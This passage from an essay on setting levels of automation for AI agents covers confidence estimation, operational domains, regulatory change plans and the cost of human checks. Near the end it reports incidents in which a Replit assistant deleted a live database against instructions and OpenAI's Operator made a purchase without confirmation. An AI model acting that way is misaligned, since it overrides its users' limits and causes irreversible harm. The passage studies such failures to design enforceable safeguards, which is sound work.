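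This kind of adjustment can't improve the ranking, however, and an AUROC of 0.64 means the ranking is weak. If the confidence scores for successes and failures followed two bell curves of equal width, and 27% of attempts succeeded overall, only about 47% of the most confident tenth of attempts would succeed.

### Training better estimates

Training can improve the ranking. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step its chance of eventually completing the task. For a stated confidence c, the reward was

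1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. A model that succeeds 30% of the time in some situation earns the highest average reward by stating 30%.

Training raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 on recorded attempts at household tasks, text games and online shopping, all simulated. Some of the improvement probably reflects how long the agent had been working, since an agent still working after many steps is often struggling. A formula that used only the step number and output length scored between 0.79 and 0.86. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained model scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, still clearly better than before training.

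The trained agent was also better at recognising tasks it would fail than at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. Recognising those tasks could help a designer decide what to delegate, but it helps less in deciding when to interrupt.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. Teaching the models to reproduce the correct choice cut their performance, on average, to about a third of its original level on mathematics and a fifth on science. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct choices, preserved their performance and usually produced better choices.

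A model can also choose to solve the right number of problems but pick some of the wrong ones. After another kind of training, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, yet 21% of its choices were wrong, compared with 12% after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right, so a user who got only one attempt would see more failures.

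These were small models doing tasks whose answers a program could check, and comparable training may be harder for legal advice or business strategy. Setting a threshold also takes as much testing as rating the model on one kind of case, and a model update could invalidate the result.

### Approving one version for stated conditions

Engineers who build self-driving cars define the conditions in which a car should work, called its operational design domain, rather than try to show that it can drive anywhere. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) lists road types, speed ranges and environmental conditions as examples. The car also has to detect when it has left this domain and then reach a safe state, for example by slowing down and stopping.

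Khlaaf proposes the same approach for general-purpose AI, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Her domains also describe the people involved, the ways a system receives and sends information, and the groups it might harm. She compares this approach to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements rather than aircraft in general.

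Pan and colleagues say that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. That evidence no longer holds when the model, its documents or its tools change, so approval applies only to the system that engineers tested. A levels-of-automation model could adopt this rule by tying each assigned level to a system version and a set of conditions, and lowering the level when the system is used outside them.

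That rule could be burdensome for software that changes often. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. A plan for software that looks for strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the software still finds 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. It could also limit negative flips, so that an acceptable average doesn't hide new errors.

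Such a plan suits a company that controls its own model, but it is harder to use with a hosted model because the company selling the medical product may not know what the model's developer will change. Zhiyin Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that a new model version can undermine earlier testing and may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator. The company could choose a snapshot of the model and run the plan's tests before moving to the next one, but it would have to finish before the developer retired the old snapshot.

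### Whether language tasks can have boundaries

Restricting an assistant to certain topics is now fairly easy, at least for ordinary questions. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up assistants for 21 purposes and asked them plainly unrelated exam questions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 refused between 95% and 99.9% of them, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 7.9%. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) aims to put a mathematical upper limit on the chance that a model answers outside its domain, even when someone is trying to make it do so.

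Real requests can be closer to the boundary than exam questions. In Zhou's example, an assistant for clinical research software is supposed to answer questions about the software, but a user asks it which treatment to choose. Even a medically correct answer might be one the company has no permission to provide. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) also makes permission part of the domain. Its example is a robot that can safely cross a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to at certain hours.

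The main weakness of domains for language tasks is that keeping a model on its topic doesn't make its answers there reliable. Rain and road type are useful limits for a car because they affect its driving and the car can detect them. The corresponding conditions for a language model are often unknown. Mertens and colleagues found that task length barely predicted failure. An assistant restricted to business advice could still have failed on the Kleding case.

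Boundaries work better when a company can also restrict the form of the input. For example, it might let a model read the date, supplier and total on one-page English invoices from 40 known suppliers. An ordinary program could check that each document meets those conditions and send the rest to a person. Testers could collect a realistic sample of the invoices the model would read. The company would have a dependable invoice reader but lose most of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model attractive.

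### Authority based on catching and undoing errors

If a designer can't find out exactly how reliable a machine is, she can look instead at what happens when it makes a mistake. Let e be the machine's error rate, L the cost of an error that nobody catches in time, c the cost of a check, and d the share of errors the check catches. If fixing a caught error costs nothing, the expected costs per case are

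without a check: eL

with a check: c + e(1 − d)L

so the check is worthwhile when e is greater than c/(dL).

Suppose an AI office assistant drafts replies to suppliers and pays their invoices, and is right 95% of the time at both. A check takes an employee two minutes, costs $1 and catches 90% of errors. A bad draft costs $5, because whoever reads it before it is sent has to rewrite it. A wrong payment costs $5,000 if the money can't be recovered, but $50 if the bank can recall it and the company's daily accounts reliably reveal the mistake.

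| | Draft reply | Final payment | Payment the bank can recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | $5 | $5,000 | $50 |
| Expected cost without a check | $0.25 | $250 | $2.50 |
| Expected cost with a check | $1.03 | $26 | $1.25 |
| Reliability at which the check stops being worthwhile | 78% | 99.98% | 98% |

The assistant should therefore save drafts without asking and tell the employee afterwards (level 7), but wait for approval before making a final payment (level 5). Both decisions would be the same at any reliability between 78% and 99.98%, so the designer doesn't need an accurate rating or a list of the assistant's weak spots to make them. She needs an accurate rating only for payments the bank can recall. At 95% reliability, these payments still need approval, while at 99% the assistant could pay first and report afterwards.

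This approach differs from the 2000 model partly in emphasis. The 2000 model considers consequences alongside reliability, while this approach uses consequences to set the level of automation first and considers reliability only where it could change the decision.

### The cost of checking

Checking 1,000 final payments a month takes about 33 hours and costs $1,000. The errors the employee misses cost $25,000, so the quality of the check matters far more than its price. A second employee who independently caught 90% of the remaining errors would cost another $1,000 and save $22,500. If the first employee grew used to seeing correct payments and caught only half the errors, the expected cost per payment would rise from $26 to $126.

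The main weakness of this approach is that it relies less on the machine's reliability and more on the checker's, which may be just as uneven. A checker can easily compare a wrong account number with a supplier's records, but a wrong diagnosis or business recommendation may look as convincing as a right one, as the trials with doctors and consultants showed. People also can't undo an error they haven't noticed, even if it would have been easy to correct.

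AI reviewers are cheaper but still miss many failed repairs. Kaddour and colleagues found that an AI review of a software repair cost 23 cents, or 52 cents when the reviewer was told to look for bugs. The ordinary reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the repairs that failed. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced that to 45%, so an organisation that automatically accepted every repair rated at 70% or higher would still let through nearly half the failures.

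A check also has to be one the machine can't skip. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an AI assistant from Replit, a programming company, deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent no more access than an untrusted account would have, and enforcing approvals with separate software that the agent can't override. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI in running computer networks, reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can change a live system. These recommendations are based on incidents and engineering experience, and the incidents don't show how often such safeguards would prevent harm.

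Separate software can also limit the damage from an error that every check misses. The company might allow payments only to existing suppliers, for amounts that match an order, and up to $500. A mistake would then cost at most $500, so the company could reasonably drop the employee's check once the assistant was 99.8% reliable, instead of 99.98%.
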